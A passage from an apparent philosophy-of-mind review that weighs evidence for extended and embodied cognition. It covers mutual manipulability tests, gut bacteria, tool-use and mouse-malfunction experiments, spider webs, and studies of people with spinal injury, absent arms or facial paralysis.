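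Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that the choice between the two accounts depends on what people want from a theory. If nobody can ever separate the copying from the eye movements, the claim that the eye movements are part of the copying explains why. A purely causal account does not explain this, but it is simpler because it adds no part-whole relation, and it probably fits better with what most cognitive scientists already believe. Baumgartner and Wilutzky expect each side to prefer the virtues that favour its own view.

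This argument proves less about the extended mind than it seems to, because it also implies that no experiment has established that the hippocampus is part of a rat's spatial memory. Scientists are confident that it is, and if their confidence is reasonable, a claim about parts can be reasonable without a decisive experiment. But everyone agrees that a rat's memory is somewhere in the rat, and usually that it is in the brain. There is no such agreement about fingers or eye movements, so the charge that the relaxed test presupposes the boundary is more damaging.

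### Between the question and the answer

In 2021, Craver and the philosophers Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich revised the test so that nobody has to intervene on a whole activity. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion in the extended cognition debate*, explain and defend the new version. It identifies an activity by what starts it, ψ_in, and the result it ends in, ψ_out. A part is something that lies causally between them. The two conditions become:

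- **M1:** change φ and see whether ψ_out changes.
- **M2:** bring about ψ_in, check that ψ_out follows, and see whether φ changes along the way.

Both are ordinary causal experiments, so the objection about fat-handed interventions no longer applies. In the block-copying task, ψ_in consists of the instructions, the starting arrangement of the blocks and the signal to begin, and ψ_out is the person's performance. The eye movements occur in between, and suppressing them slows the performance. Gillett and colleagues infer that something outside the brain can do a job that psychologists had assigned to working memory, the short-term store for information in use. They present the test as a way to gather evidence about parts, not as a definition of a part.

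A brain-bound theorist can reject this conclusion by agreeing that eye movements are part of copying blocks but denying that every part of the task is thinking. On their view, the thinking begins when signals from the eyes reach the brain and ends when commands leave it.

This reply is harder to maintain than it seems. Copying the pattern takes many looks, so most of the eye movements occur after the first signals have reached the brain and before the last command has left it. To exclude them, the brain-bound theorist has to divide the task into many short episodes of thinking, each beginning with a new view and ending with a new command, so that the eye movements fall between episodes. Similarly, a child who adds five to seven on their fingers would be doing several brief pieces of thinking, joined by hand movements, rather than one addition lasting several seconds.

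I think this is a real problem for the brain-bound view, because the addition is what takes the child from "five and seven" to "twelve", and none of the brief pieces does that alone. But treating everything in between as part of the child's thinking is a problem too. If the child asks an older sister for the answer, the sister's brain also lies causally between the question and the answer, and few people would count it as part of the child's mind. The revised test can identify what lies between two endpoints once someone has chosen them, but it can't establish that the whole path is one person's thinking.

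### Arms that pass the test

The philosopher Beate Krickel pointed out that arm movements pass this test too. Starting the block-copying task makes people's arms move, and holding their arms still would stop them copying. But moving a mouse is hardly part of remembering a pattern. Psychologists can't observe memory directly, so they measure some behaviour that depends on it, and that behaviour will always come between the start of the task and the result.

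The same problem arises inside the brain. Mckilliam notes that a rat's motor cortex is active while the rat runs through a maze, and that damaging it makes the rat worse at the task. This doesn't show that the motor cortex is part of spatial memory, since the rat may need it only to run. In Mckilliam's view, researchers can't use mutual manipulability to tell when an experiment has gone wrong in this way. They need other evidence, such as how specific the effects are.

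According to Gillett and colleagues, Krickel's solution is to vary how experimenters set the task and measure the result. Something is part of the ability only if it passes the test under all these variations. Arm movements fail, because people could say where each block should go instead of moving it. Eye movements are supposed to pass, because they have a deeper connection with the ability.

Whether eye movements count as part of the ability to copy a pattern depends on how one describes the ability. A person could reproduce a pattern without looking at a model if someone read it aloud, and a blind person could copy a pattern of raised blocks by touch. Every case involves eye movements only if the ability is copying a pattern that one *sees*. A psychologist studying memory for patterns in general would have to leave out eye movements, along with the visual areas of the brain.

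Finger counting does better. An experimenter could ask "What is five plus seven?" aloud or in writing, and the child could answer by speaking or by pressing a key, but a child who relies on finger counting would raise five fingers in every version. Krickel's solution therefore distinguishes using a finger to count from using it to press the answer key, as an embodied theorist needs. But a child who relied on pencil marks would also make them in every version, so the solution gives no reason to draw the mind's boundary at the skin.

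### Gut bacteria as parts of the mind

In *Beyond the 'second brain'*, Gou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use mutual manipulability to argue that gut bacteria are part of some cognitive processes. They limit the claim to processes that depend heavily on sensing the body's internal state, such as quickly judging whether something is safe or threatening. They do not extend it to abstract reasoning, language or memory for past events.

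Gou and colleagues propose five signs that something is a constituent: it is inside the body, is always present, is integrated with several bodily systems, continually contributes to how thinking is organised, and is needed for normal development. They also argue that gut bacteria satisfy both halves of the manipulability test, because changing the bacteria changes emotional responses and stress changes the bacteria.

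There are several kinds of evidence that gut bacteria affect emotion. Mice raised without gut bacteria show abnormal anxiety-like behaviour, which a transplant of bacteria can reverse. Animals given gut bacteria from people with depression showed signs of anxiety and lost interest in rewards within weeks. Some bacterial products take seconds to minutes to activate the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain. In some controlled trials, probiotics reduced people's anxiety and improved their working memory, though the effects varied considerably from person to person.

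However, most of these interventions are far from ideal. A mouse raised without bacteria also has an abnormal stress system and a defective barrier between its blood and its brain. Its behaviour shows that bacteria matter for a mouse's health and development, but not that they are part of how it judges a threat.

Timing is another problem, because the revised test requires the bacteria to change after the threat appears and affect the judgement before it is complete. A quick judgement may take about a second, while the mix of bacteria in the gut can take up to two days to respond to a change of diet. Gou and colleagues also describe a faster loop, in which stress alters conditions in the gut, the bacteria respond, and signals return to the brain through the vagus nerve. But if those signals take seconds to minutes to have an effect, they will usually be too late to influence a quick judgement.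 The bacteria are therefore more likely to be part of a long bout of worry than of a sudden fright.

A looser test that allowed the two directions of influence to operate at different times would count much more than bacteria as part of thinking. Fear releases adrenaline and makes the heart beat faster, and both can affect how frightened a person feels. Gou and colleagues accept that hormones may sometimes be constituents too. Enactivists might welcome this result, because they hold that the mind belongs to the whole living body. For anyone else, it suggests that the looser test can't distinguish the parts of thinking from the bodily conditions that affect it.

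Gou and colleagues concede that much of the evidence most directly supports the view that bacteria only regulate these conditions. They suggest that experiments on the vagus nerve could help to decide whether the bacteria are constituents instead. If blocking the nerve stops bacteria from affecting behaviour, they think this favours the constituent view. But blocking the nerve also prevents the signals from reaching the brain, so a brain-bound theorist would expect the same result, and it would not favour either view.

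### Drawing the boundary with statistics

Another way to look for the boundary uses Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, b, learning about the outside, e, gives you no more information about the inside, i. In symbols, p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b). A brain's blanket might consist of the nerve signals that enter it and the commands that leave it. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has used this idea, a statistical version of the screening-off argument, to defend a boundary around the brain. The main objection is that Markov blankets are too easy to find, since a single cell can have one, and so can a whole body or a child together with a pencil and a sheet of paper. In 2022, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues also argued that Markov blankets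 are features of statistical models, and that treating them as real boundaries in the world requires further philosophical assumptions. Whether a modeler finds a blanket at the edge of the brain or further out can depend on whether they count the child's fingers as part of the system.

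## Whether people use tools as they use their own memory and limbs

The extended and embedded views both predict that people will rely on notebooks and tools and do worse without them, so an experiment favours the extended view only if it finds something the embedded view gives no reason to expect. Researchers have tested whether people use outside information as readily as their own memories, whether a person and a tool behave like a single system, and whether a skilled user's brain treats the tool as a limb.

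The extended view doesn't strictly require any of these results. They matter most to defenders who rely on the parity principle, since those who stress how tools complement the brain wouldn't expect people to treat a notebook exactly like their own memory.

### Looking it up or remembering it

The psychologists Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu had people program a simulated video recorder to record television shows. One group could see the details of each show, such as its channel and starting time. Another had to click on a grey box to uncover each detail, and a third learned the details beforehand. Gray and Fu found that people tended to use whichever source took less effort, even when the difference was a fraction of a second. They relied on half-remembered details when the correct ones were on the screen, and made more mistakes as a result. Their choices made sense if they treated time spent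 remembering the same as time spent looking or moving the mouse.

Andy Clark has used these experiments to argue that the brain is impartial about where information is stored. This fits the extended view well, but it also fits the embedded view. Someone who needs milk may not care whether it comes from the fridge or the corner shop, as long as it's quick, but that doesn't make the shop part of the kitchen. A brain that uses outside aids efficiently would also weigh the time needed to look something up against the time needed to remember it, as the people who copied coloured blocks seemed to do when they kept looking back at the model.

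In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner studied what people remember when they expect a computer to store information. People typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed it would erase the statements later recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them, and telling people to memorise the statements made little difference. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

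The folder result makes it harder to treat the computer like Otto's notebook. Sparrow's participants seemed to remember where the information was instead of the information itself, whereas Clark denied that Otto relies on a belief about where the address is written. People also don't usually have to remember where a fact is stored in their own memory to recall it.

Later attempts to repeat these experiments had mixed results. In 2018, the Social Sciences Replication Project failed to reproduce another finding from the same paper, that difficult questions make people think of computers. That failure doesn't bear directly on the finding about saved statements. In 2021, Joyce Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to think the computer would save it reliably. This result fits the extended view, because trust was one of Clark's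 conditions for a resource to count as part of the mind. However, people could also sensibly trust a reliable assistant with a phone number without thinking of the assistant as part of their own memory.

Generative AI makes the comparison with memory harder, because it can supply text that the user didn't already know. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just produced, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. The gap was much smaller in later sessions, when people could expect the question. The ChatGPT users may never have had the thoughts in their essays, so the essays are a poor match for Otto's notebook.

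### A computer mouse that malfunctions

The philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that someone hammering smoothly thinks about what they are building and hardly notices the hammer. If the hammer is too heavy, they start thinking about it. Some defenders of the extended view conclude that a tool is part of the cognitive system while it works well and stops being part of it when it fails. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, looked for this change in how people move.

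Six students used a computer mouse to keep a dot near the middle of an on-screen enclosure while counting backwards in threes. The dot moved away from the pointer, as a sheep runs from a dog. About half a minute into each one-minute trial, the pointer jumped around its proper position for three seconds, then returned to normal.

Dotov and colleagues tracked each student's hand and analysed the irregularities in its movement as follows:

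1. They took the hand's sideways acceleration over five seconds and turned it into a running total.
2. They divided the running total into blocks of n measurements, fitted a straight line to each block, and subtracted the line.
3. They calculated F(n), the typical size of the fluctuations that were left.
4. They repeated this with blocks of other lengths. When F(n) grows in proportion to n^α, the exponent α indicates how strongly movements at different times are related.

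In white noise, each measurement is independent of the earlier ones and α is 0.5, so doubling the block length makes the fluctuations about 1.4 times as large. In pink noise, also called 1/f noise, each measurement is related to much earlier ones as well as recent ones, and α is 1, so doubling the block length doubles the fluctuations. The intervals between healthy heartbeats show a similar pattern.

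α was above 0.5 while the mouse worked properly. It fell during the malfunction, though not quite to the level of white noise, and rose again afterwards. The fall may have been incomplete partly because each five-second stretch that included the malfunction also included at least two seconds of normal use.

Dotov and colleagues connect this result to the extended mind through a theory about what causes pink noise. In some systems, each part has a fixed job and passes its results to the next. In an "interaction-dominant" system, the parts change one another's behaviour so much that no part has a separate job. According to the theory, pink noise is a sign of an interaction-dominant system. Dotov and colleagues found pink noise where the hand meets the mouse, so they concluded that the person and the mouse were a single system until the malfunction disrupted it.

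In a second experiment, they analysed data from nine people, who counted more slowly while the mouse malfunctioned. They took this as indirect evidence that the mouse had become an object of attention. An embedded theorist would also expect the slowdown, because a faulty tool is distracting.

The fall in α may also have a simple explanation. The program made the pointer jump by random amounts, and a hand that tries to correct random jumps will probably move more randomly itself, whether or not the mouse had ever been part of anyone's mind. Stress could have contributed too. In *The Over-Extended Mind?*, Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), who accept the argument from pink noise, report that Dotov's team also found increases in heart rate, breathing rate and the skin's electrical response when the pattern changed.

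Researchers also disagree about the theory linking pink noise to interaction-dominant systems. Van Orden, Holden and Turvey defended the link in *Human Cognition and 1/f Scaling* after other psychologists had questioned the data and analyses behind it. But in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality* (Nie, Dotov and Chemero, 2011), the team that ran the mouse experiment accepted the criticism that a system whose parts have fixed jobs can produce similar noise. Pink noise alone therefore does not show that a system is interaction-dominant.

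They therefore reanalysed their data with a more demanding measure. A single value of α is adequate only if small and large fluctuations follow the same pattern, so they estimated separate exponents for them and measured how widely these exponents spread. A wide spread is harder to explain as the work of parts with fixed jobs. The average spread fell from 0.236 before the malfunction to 0.202 during it, as they had predicted, but it was 0.199 afterwards, when the mouse was working again.

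Nie and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that people were still feeling the strain of the malfunction. If so, a low score can reflect strain instead of the loss of a part. They now described the person and mouse as one system that kept working, but less fluidly, during and after the malfunction, whereas the original idea was that a faulty tool drops out of the system. It is hard to say what result would have shown that the mouse was not part of the system at all.

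Even a perfect test for single systems would not show which parts of a system, if any, do the thinking. Meacham and Prado Casanova note that pink noise also occurs in economic systems, and few people think that an economy has a mind. Like the foxes and rabbits, a person and a computer mouse could form one system without the mouse doing any of the thinking.

A later experiment used tools that supply information. In *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021) analysed the movements of 19 blindfolded people judging whether they could walk through a gap without turning their shoulders. They explored the gap with a rod about 1.2 metres long or with an Enactive Torch, a handheld device that measures distance and vibrates a wristband more strongly when a surface is near. The average exponent was 1.29 with the rod and 1.27 with the torch, between pink noise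 and the 1.5 of a random walk. An earlier analysis had found that people judged at least as accurately with these tools as by sight, though they felt less confident.

Favela and colleagues argue that a person using either tool has the movement pattern of a single, healthy system. But they didn't measure people exploring a gap with a bare hand, and neither tool malfunctioned, so the pattern may have come from the arm alone. Nie and colleagues point out that the weight of a limb is enough to make its movements similar from one moment to the next. Favela and colleagues knew of no replicated direct test of extended cognition, and they left readers to decide whether their own results supported a brain-based or an extended explanation.

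### How the brain represents an artificial hand

Someone who has lost a hand may wear an artificial one for 14 to 16 hours a day. If the brain ever treats a tool as part of the body, it would probably do so here. In the Scientific American interview *To the Brain, a Tool Is Just a Tool*, the neuroscientist Tamar Makin and Hunter Schone, a member of Makin's group, explained how they tested this idea.

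The group studied a region of the visual cortex where the areas that respond to hands and to tools overlap. The more a person used a prosthesis, the less their brain activity for it resembled the activity for either a hand or a tool. The group then looked for the same effect in London street cleaners who had two working hands and were expert with a long-handled litter picker. The cleaners couldn't use the litter picker inside the scanner, so they watched videos in which a hand, a litter picker or a pair of tongs grasped an object. The activity for the litter picker was less like the activity for a hand in experts than in non-experts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if expertise made the brain treat a tool as a hand.

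Makin compares prosthesis users to birdwatchers. Expert birdwatchers develop more detailed representations of birds in the brain, and frequent prosthesis users seem to develop a detailed representation of a new kind of object that is neither a hand nor an ordinary tool.

However, people who used their prosthesis more also said it felt more like part of their body. The region Makin's group studied may have little to do with that feeling, since it is one visual area in a large network, and the cleaners were only watching. Areas that control movement could give different results. Makin doubts this, because moving five fingers separately is so unlike the single, rigid movement of a litter picker that the brain would gain little by controlling both the same way.

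These findings count against a common argument for the extended view, that tools become part of us because the brain learns to treat them as body parts. They are only weak evidence against the view itself, because even if the brain did represent a prosthesis as a hand, that representation would be in the brain. Favela and colleagues note that researchers who explain tool use by changes in the brain's map of the body usually see their explanation as an alternative to extended cognition.

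They also don't affect the argument about finger counting. A child could keep count just as well on an artificial hand with five movable fingers, even if the child's visual cortex never responded to it as it does to a real hand.

### Thinking with a web

Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, argue that a spider's mind includes its web. They chose spiders because brains use a lot of energy, proportionally more in small animals, and a small predator that eats many kinds of prey must process a lot of information. Natural selection might therefore favour spiders that use their webs to process some of that information.

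Their first example is attention. Spiders pull harder on the threads in parts of the web where they often catch prey. In some experiments, researchers tightened the threads in one area by shifting the web's supports, and the spiders responded faster to vibrations from that area. A spider's hunger also affects its web, since hungry spiders tighten their threads and then respond even to small fruit flies. When researchers offered prey only on the horizontal threads, spiders learned to pull those threads harder.

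Japyassú and Laland apply the mutual manipulability test to these results and conclude that the threads are part of the spider's attention. Tight threads carry some vibrations better than loose ones, so whether a spider attacks a fly depends partly on what happens in the silk before any signal reaches its brain. They add that the spider adjusts how the threads change the vibrations, so the threads do more than pass them on.

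An embedded theorist can compare this to someone who cups a hand behind their ear. The hand changes which sounds reach the ear, and the person cups it more when they want to hear better. Cupping the hand would pass the same test, but it seems natural to say that the hand helps the person listen and the attention is in the brain. Japyassú and Laland define cognition broadly, as acquiring, processing, storing and using information. This definition makes it easy to count the threads as part of cognition, but a brain-bound theorist has no reason to accept it.

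The second example is web building. Before an orb-weaving spider lays its sticky spiral, it builds a temporary spiral of ordinary thread. It then uses the temporary spiral and the sticky loops it has already laid to decide where to attach the next piece. If researchers remove part of the temporary spiral, the distances there no longer match the ones the spider has just measured, and it often ignores some of the threads in front of it. Changes to the nervous system also affect the web. Amphetamine makes the spacing irregular, and LSD makes the web unusually regular.

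To show how much the threads help, Japyassú and Laland imagine a spider that makes all the movements of web-building without producing silk. It would have to remember its whole path to avoid attaching two imaginary threads at the same point. A real spider can forget most of its path because the threads mark it. Birds that hide food in thousands of places can't mark them so obviously, because other birds would steal the food. They have to remember the places, and in some species, populations that depend more on hidden food have a larger hippocampus.

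This is a clear case of an animal using something it made to reduce the load on its memory, but it doesn't show that the web *is* memory. Spiders still have to remember some distances while they walk between attachment points, and when threads are missing, they sometimes rely on a distance they measured earlier. An embedded theorist would say that the spider's brain combines what it remembers with what it feels in the web.

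Japyassú and Laland also make a prediction about the brain size of *Argyrodes*, tiny spiders that live by stealing from other spiders' webs and have lost the ability to build their own. If web-building needed a lot of brain tissue, these spiders should have been able to save energy by evolving smaller brains for their size, but they haven't. Japyassú and Laland conclude that web-building never took up much of the brain, because much of the processing happened in the web.

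This may be a problem for someone who thinks that a spider plans the whole web in its head, but not for the embedded view, which also predicts that an animal will need less brain tissue if it can use its surroundings. *Argyrodes* may also need some of the same abilities to find its way around other spiders' webs, so the tissue might still be useful.

The test also has the strange result that a spider's mind would include its brain and its silk, but not the organs that connect them. These organs are slits in the spider's legs that detect vibrations from the web and filter out the low frequencies typical of wind. Japyassú and Laland do not count them as part of the extended mind because they find no sign that the brain can change how the organs work, though they allow that the organs may be examples of embodied cognition in a broader sense.

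## What happens to thought when the body is lost or was never there

Researchers can learn what the body contributes to thinking from injury and illness, which take something away from the body, as well as from tools, which add something to it. Suppose an accountant who learned to add on her fingers loses both hands and can still add five to seven. She doesn't need her fingers to add now, but she may have needed them to learn, and they may have been part of her adding when she used them.

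Suppose instead that she gets worse at adding. As with the child in mittens, this doesn't show that she has lost part of what did the adding. Her brain no longer receives signals from her hands, the areas that used to receive them may now respond to other parts of the body, and she may be in pain or sleeping badly. So a body part isn't necessary for thought that survives its loss, but a decline in thought doesn't show that the part did any of the thinking.

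People born without a body part provide a stricter test, because the part can't have helped them learn. If someone who never had fingers adds as well as anyone else, fingers aren't necessary for learning to add either. But that person may have found an unusual way to add, so the result doesn't show how everyone else does it.

### Whether re-enacting an experience is necessary

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, examine what studies of patients and healthy people can establish. They focus mainly on weak embodiment, the view that someone who hears "kick" partly re-enacts a kick in the brain's motor areas. They consider whether this re-enactment is necessary for understanding the word, helps without being necessary, or makes no difference.

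Evidence from people born without a limb can't easily settle this, because most concepts involve several senses. Someone who has never had arms has still seen other people wave and throw, and may re-enact the sight of these actions instead of the movements. Ostarek and Bottini therefore recommend studying concepts that depend on a single sense, such as colour.

People blind from birth can learn a surprising amount about colour from other people, although in one study they did not seem to know what colours animals usually are. They know that lemons tend to be the same colour as one another, whereas cars can be any colour. Some also judge the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, and their answers form the usual colour wheel. Brain scans suggest that blind people store this knowledge differently. In sighted people, activity in a visual area reflected how similar two colours were,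 while in blind people, activity in areas associated with language did. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that people can have a concept without re-enacting an experience of the thing.

Experiments that interfere with healthy people's senses are better at showing whether re-enactment normally helps. In one, 205 people judged whether words referred to living things while doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The more visual experience people had of the thing a word referred to, the more the task interfered with their judgement. The evidence about movement is less consistent. Magnetic pulses applied to the motor cortex sped up people's responses to action verbs in some experiments, slowed them in others, and had no effect in still others.

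All of these findings are about weak embodiment. Evidence for strong embodiment has to come from the rest of the body.

### When the brain loses contact with the body

A spinal cord injury can stop signals between the brain and the body below the injury. The person can't feel or move those parts, though the body looks much the same as before and the brain may be unharmed. Moro, Scandola and Aglioti (2022), in *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us*, argue that this makes spinal injury an especially good test of the body's role in thinking. Researchers can also compare body parts within the same person, because someone with paraplegia has lost contact with the legs but not the arms.

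In one experiment, people with paraplegia looked at a picture of a young man making a movement and then tried to pick out the same picture from a pair. The wrong picture showed either a different man in the same position or the same man in a different position. People with paraplegia did worse than able-bodied people when the pictures differed in the lower body, but just as well when they differed in the upper body. This is surprising because the task seems to require only good eyesight.

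Other studies found similar patterns in people with paraplegia. They often say that they walk in their dreams, but many find it hard to imagine how moving their legs would feel, though they can easily picture the movement as an onlooker would see it. They also represent the space near their feet differently, but not the space near their hands. Having someone else move their legs for fifteen minutes reversed this difference.

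Spinal injury can also lead to new abilities. Researchers showed people videos of someone trying to get up a step in a wheelchair or on rollerblades, and stopped each video before the end. Viewers predicted whether the person would succeed, fail to get up or fall over. People with paraplegia were best at predicting the wheelchair videos, and experienced skaters were best at the rollerblade videos. Physiotherapists who had worked with wheelchair users but did not use wheelchairs themselves were only average at both, so seeing wheelchairs used was apparently less helpful than using one.

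Moro and colleagues conclude that cognition is embodied, at least for these abilities. They report the direction of the effects but not the number of people tested, so it is hard to judge how reliable each effect is. But pain, low mood or an unnoticed head injury would not easily explain the pattern, since none of these should affect judgements about legs but spare judgements about arms.

The results are not entirely consistent. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports an experiment that used sounds instead of pictures. The researchers expected people with paraplegia to have trouble recognising the sounds of leg actions, but the patients recognised them as well as able-bodied people did, and as well as they recognised those of arm actions.

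Moro and colleagues also say that the findings support theories on which the sensory parts of the body are constituents of experience, but this doesn't follow. After the injury, the brain stops receiving signals from the legs, and brain scans show that it reorganises. The legs could therefore have been causes that kept certain brain processes in good order, without being constituents of experience. The improvement after someone moves a patient's legs fits this explanation well, because Moro and colleagues think it probably depends on sensations from above the injury, which can still reach the brain.

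Most of these tasks are also about bodies, movement or nearby space. Preliminary reports describe worse attention and memory after spinal injury, but pain, poor sleep and unnoticed head injuries are more plausible explanations here, because nothing links these problems to one part of the body. Moro and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether spinal injury affects language or social understanding.

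Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme loss of movement. Damage to the brainstem leaves people awake but unable to speak or move, though they can usually still blink and make some eye movements. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in this condition, blinking one eye to choose each letter. In 2008, Caroline Schnakers and colleagues gave ten people with the syndrome tests of memory, attention and language that they could answer with their eyes. As a group, they did about as well as healthy people who answered the same way.

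This is good evidence that people can remember and reason while almost completely unable to move. It is weaker evidence about signals from the body, because many people with locked-in syndrome can still feel their bodies. Moro and colleagues note that some studies found changes in how these patients represent the body. But the syndrome is rare, communication is slow, and the damage is in the brain, so they consider it less informative than spinal injury.

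A few people have the opposite problem. They can move but have lost their senses of touch and position. The best known is Ian Waterman, who lost both below the neck after an illness at nineteen and had to learn to control his limbs again by watching them.

In 2005, Simone Bosbach and colleagues showed Waterman and a woman with a similar condition videos of someone lifting boxes. Both patients could judge how heavy a box was, but they were worse than people with normal sensation at judging how heavy the lifter had *expected* it to be. Someone who expects a heavy box and picks up a light one moves slightly differently from someone who knew it was light, and the patients had trouble interpreting this difference.

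Working out what another person expects is a clearer case of thinking than feeling one's own foot, so this is one of the more interesting results for the embodied side. However, Bosbach's team proposed that people interpret the lift by re-enacting it, and that the brain needs sensation from the body to maintain the motor representations used to do so. If so, the patients had lost motor representations in the brain, and the body's role had been to maintain them. The result also comes from only two patients.

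### Growing up without arms or facial movement

People born without arms have never sent a command to a hand or felt one move. Studying them is the closest available test of whether the concepts people can acquire depend on having a typical human body.

In one common test, people see a picture of a hand at an odd angle and say whether it is a left or a right hand. They usually take longer when the position would be awkward for their own hand, which led many researchers to think that people solve the problem by imagining their own hand moving. But Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres (2012), in *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, found that a man born without arms was as fast and accurate as other people and, like them, was slower for the awkward positions. Perhaps he had learned which positions are awkward by watching others.

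*Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020), however, found that people born with one hand made more errors than people with two hands or people who had lost a hand later. One would expect this pattern if having had a hand matters more than having one now. The two studies' results may differ because Maimon-Mor's team used pictures of more complicated finger and wrist positions.

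Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, found a similar effect of difficulty when people had to recognise whole actions. They compared eight people born without typical arms with 27 other people of about the same age. The first task used silent videos of a woman miming actions such as playing the guitar. Each clip initially lasted about a third of a second and was lengthened in steps until the viewer recognised the action. The second task used films of an actor reduced to twelve moving dots, which marked the head and the main joints. The third repeated the arm actions from the dot films with a visible actor.

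| Task | Born without typical arms | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Mimed arm actions: steps needed to recognise them (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Dot films of arm actions: correct out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Dot films of leg actions: correct out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions with a visible actor: correct out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The medians for the dot films leave out one of the eight, who had no legs either and did worse than the comparison group on both arm and leg actions. The other seven had trouble only with arm actions shown only as dots.

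Vannuscorps and Caramazza had originally concluded from a study of five of these people that vision alone is enough to recognise actions, even when there is very little to see. Three of the five recognised fewer arm actions than leg actions, even allowing for how the comparison group did, but the other two did slightly better with arm actions, which the researchers took as proof. They later calculated that about 30% of people with arms would show an even larger advantage for arm actions, so these two might still have been at some disadvantage. After testing three more people, they found a clear difference for the group and changed their minds.

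They now think people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description, without imitating it. If the match fails, covertly imitating the action in the brain's motor system may help them hold it in memory and try again. They compare this to lip-reading, which is useful in a noisy room but unnecessary in a quiet one.

Three of these people had no arms at all, while one had working hands close to the shoulders, so they differed greatly in how much experience they had of using arms or hands. The results are still strong evidence against the idea that people need to have arms, or to have ever had them, to understand ordinary arm actions. The difficulty with the dots is evidence that using arms trains the brain, which a brain-bound theorist can accept.

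Some psychologists make a similar claim about faces, that people can't recognise expressions quickly and accurately without covertly imitating them. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza, 2020) tested this with eleven people who had Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that causes severe or complete facial paralysis from birth. If the claim is true, none of them should recognise expressions as well as other people do. One clear exception would refute it, so the researchers looked at each person separately instead of relying on the average.

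They used five difficult tasks, including naming an expression shown for 150 milliseconds, judging someone's state of mind from the eyes alone, and telling real smiles from forced ones. They compared each person with 25 highly educated young adults. A person's score on a task counted as typical if it was no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average.

Two of the eleven met this standard on every task. Both had severe paralysis, and other people could not tell which expressions they were trying to copy. They were as good at recognising expressions as at recognising faces or emotional tones of voice. They also tended to confuse the same expressions as the comparison group did, so they were probably not using a completely different method.

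Only two of the eleven passed all five tasks, but the standard was strict. About a fifth of healthy people would fail any one task, and if the tasks were unrelated, only about a third would pass all five. Seven of the nine who failed at least one task also did at least as badly at recognising faces or emotional speech, and several had problems with vision. These problems may explain the failures better than the paralysis does.

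One result did fit the imitation theory's predictions. A person who could not move any part of the face was worse at telling real smiles from forced ones than at any of the three comparison tasks. But this is one result out of dozens of comparisons, so it could easily be chance. The two successful people are better evidence, because they did well on all five tasks. Vannuscorps and colleagues concede that the two might have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate. In that case, other people might still use imitation, but it would not be necessary.

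### Changing what healthy bodies do

Patients differ from other people in many ways, so psychologists also alter what healthy people do with their bodies and look for changes in what they feel or understand. Researchers in many laboratories have since run large tests of two of the most famous experiments of this kind.

The first concerns the facial feedback hypothesis, the idea that a person's facial expression affects their emotions. In 1988, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked people to hold a pen in their mouths while they rated how funny some cartoons were. Some held it between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, and others held it between their lips, which prevents one. They didn't know the experiment was about smiling, but those with the pen between their teeth rated the cartoons funnier, by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale.

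Seventeen research groups later repeated the experiment with 1,894 people. According to *Kinds of Replication*, the average difference was only 0.03. Strack objected to some details of the new studies, which used video cameras to check that people held the pen correctly. Being filmed might have made people self-conscious and weakened the effect.

*A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) then tested three ways of producing a smile on 3,878 people in 19 countries. Some copied a smiling face, some followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and some held a pen in their mouths. The first two methods made people feel happier, even when there was nothing else to be happy about. The evidence for the pen was less conclusive.

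This is awkward, because the pen was supposed to rule out people reporting that they feel happy just because they know they are smiling. People who deliberately smile may guess what the experimenter expects, or may think of something pleasant. A more recent paper, *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, did find that people who held the pen between their teeth rated happy faces more positively, though it made no difference to how they rated neutral or angry ones. So smiling probably can affect how people feel, but it remains uncertain whether a smile they don't notice has any effect.

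The other experiment is about language. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak gave people sentences such as "Art handed you the pen", which describes a movement towards the listener, and "You handed Art the pen", which describes a movement away. People showed that a sentence made sense by moving a hand either towards or away from themselves to press a button. In one experiment with 35 people, they responded faster when the two directions matched. The effect was 155 milliseconds, or about 9% of the average response time. Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that people understand the sentence partly by re-enacting the movement, which prepares the hand to move the same way.

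Other researchers reported similar results, but some could not reproduce them. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, therefore organised a test in 18 laboratories. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. After exclusions, they had data from 1,278 people, and each trial worked as follows:

1. The person held down a key in the middle of a keyboard turned sideways and heard a sentence through headphones.
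2. A grey or black square on the screen showed which of two other keys to use, one nearer the body and one further away.
3. If the sentence made sense, the person let go of the middle key and pressed the key that matched the square.
4. If it was nonsense, such as "Art the pen handed you", the person kept holding the middle key.

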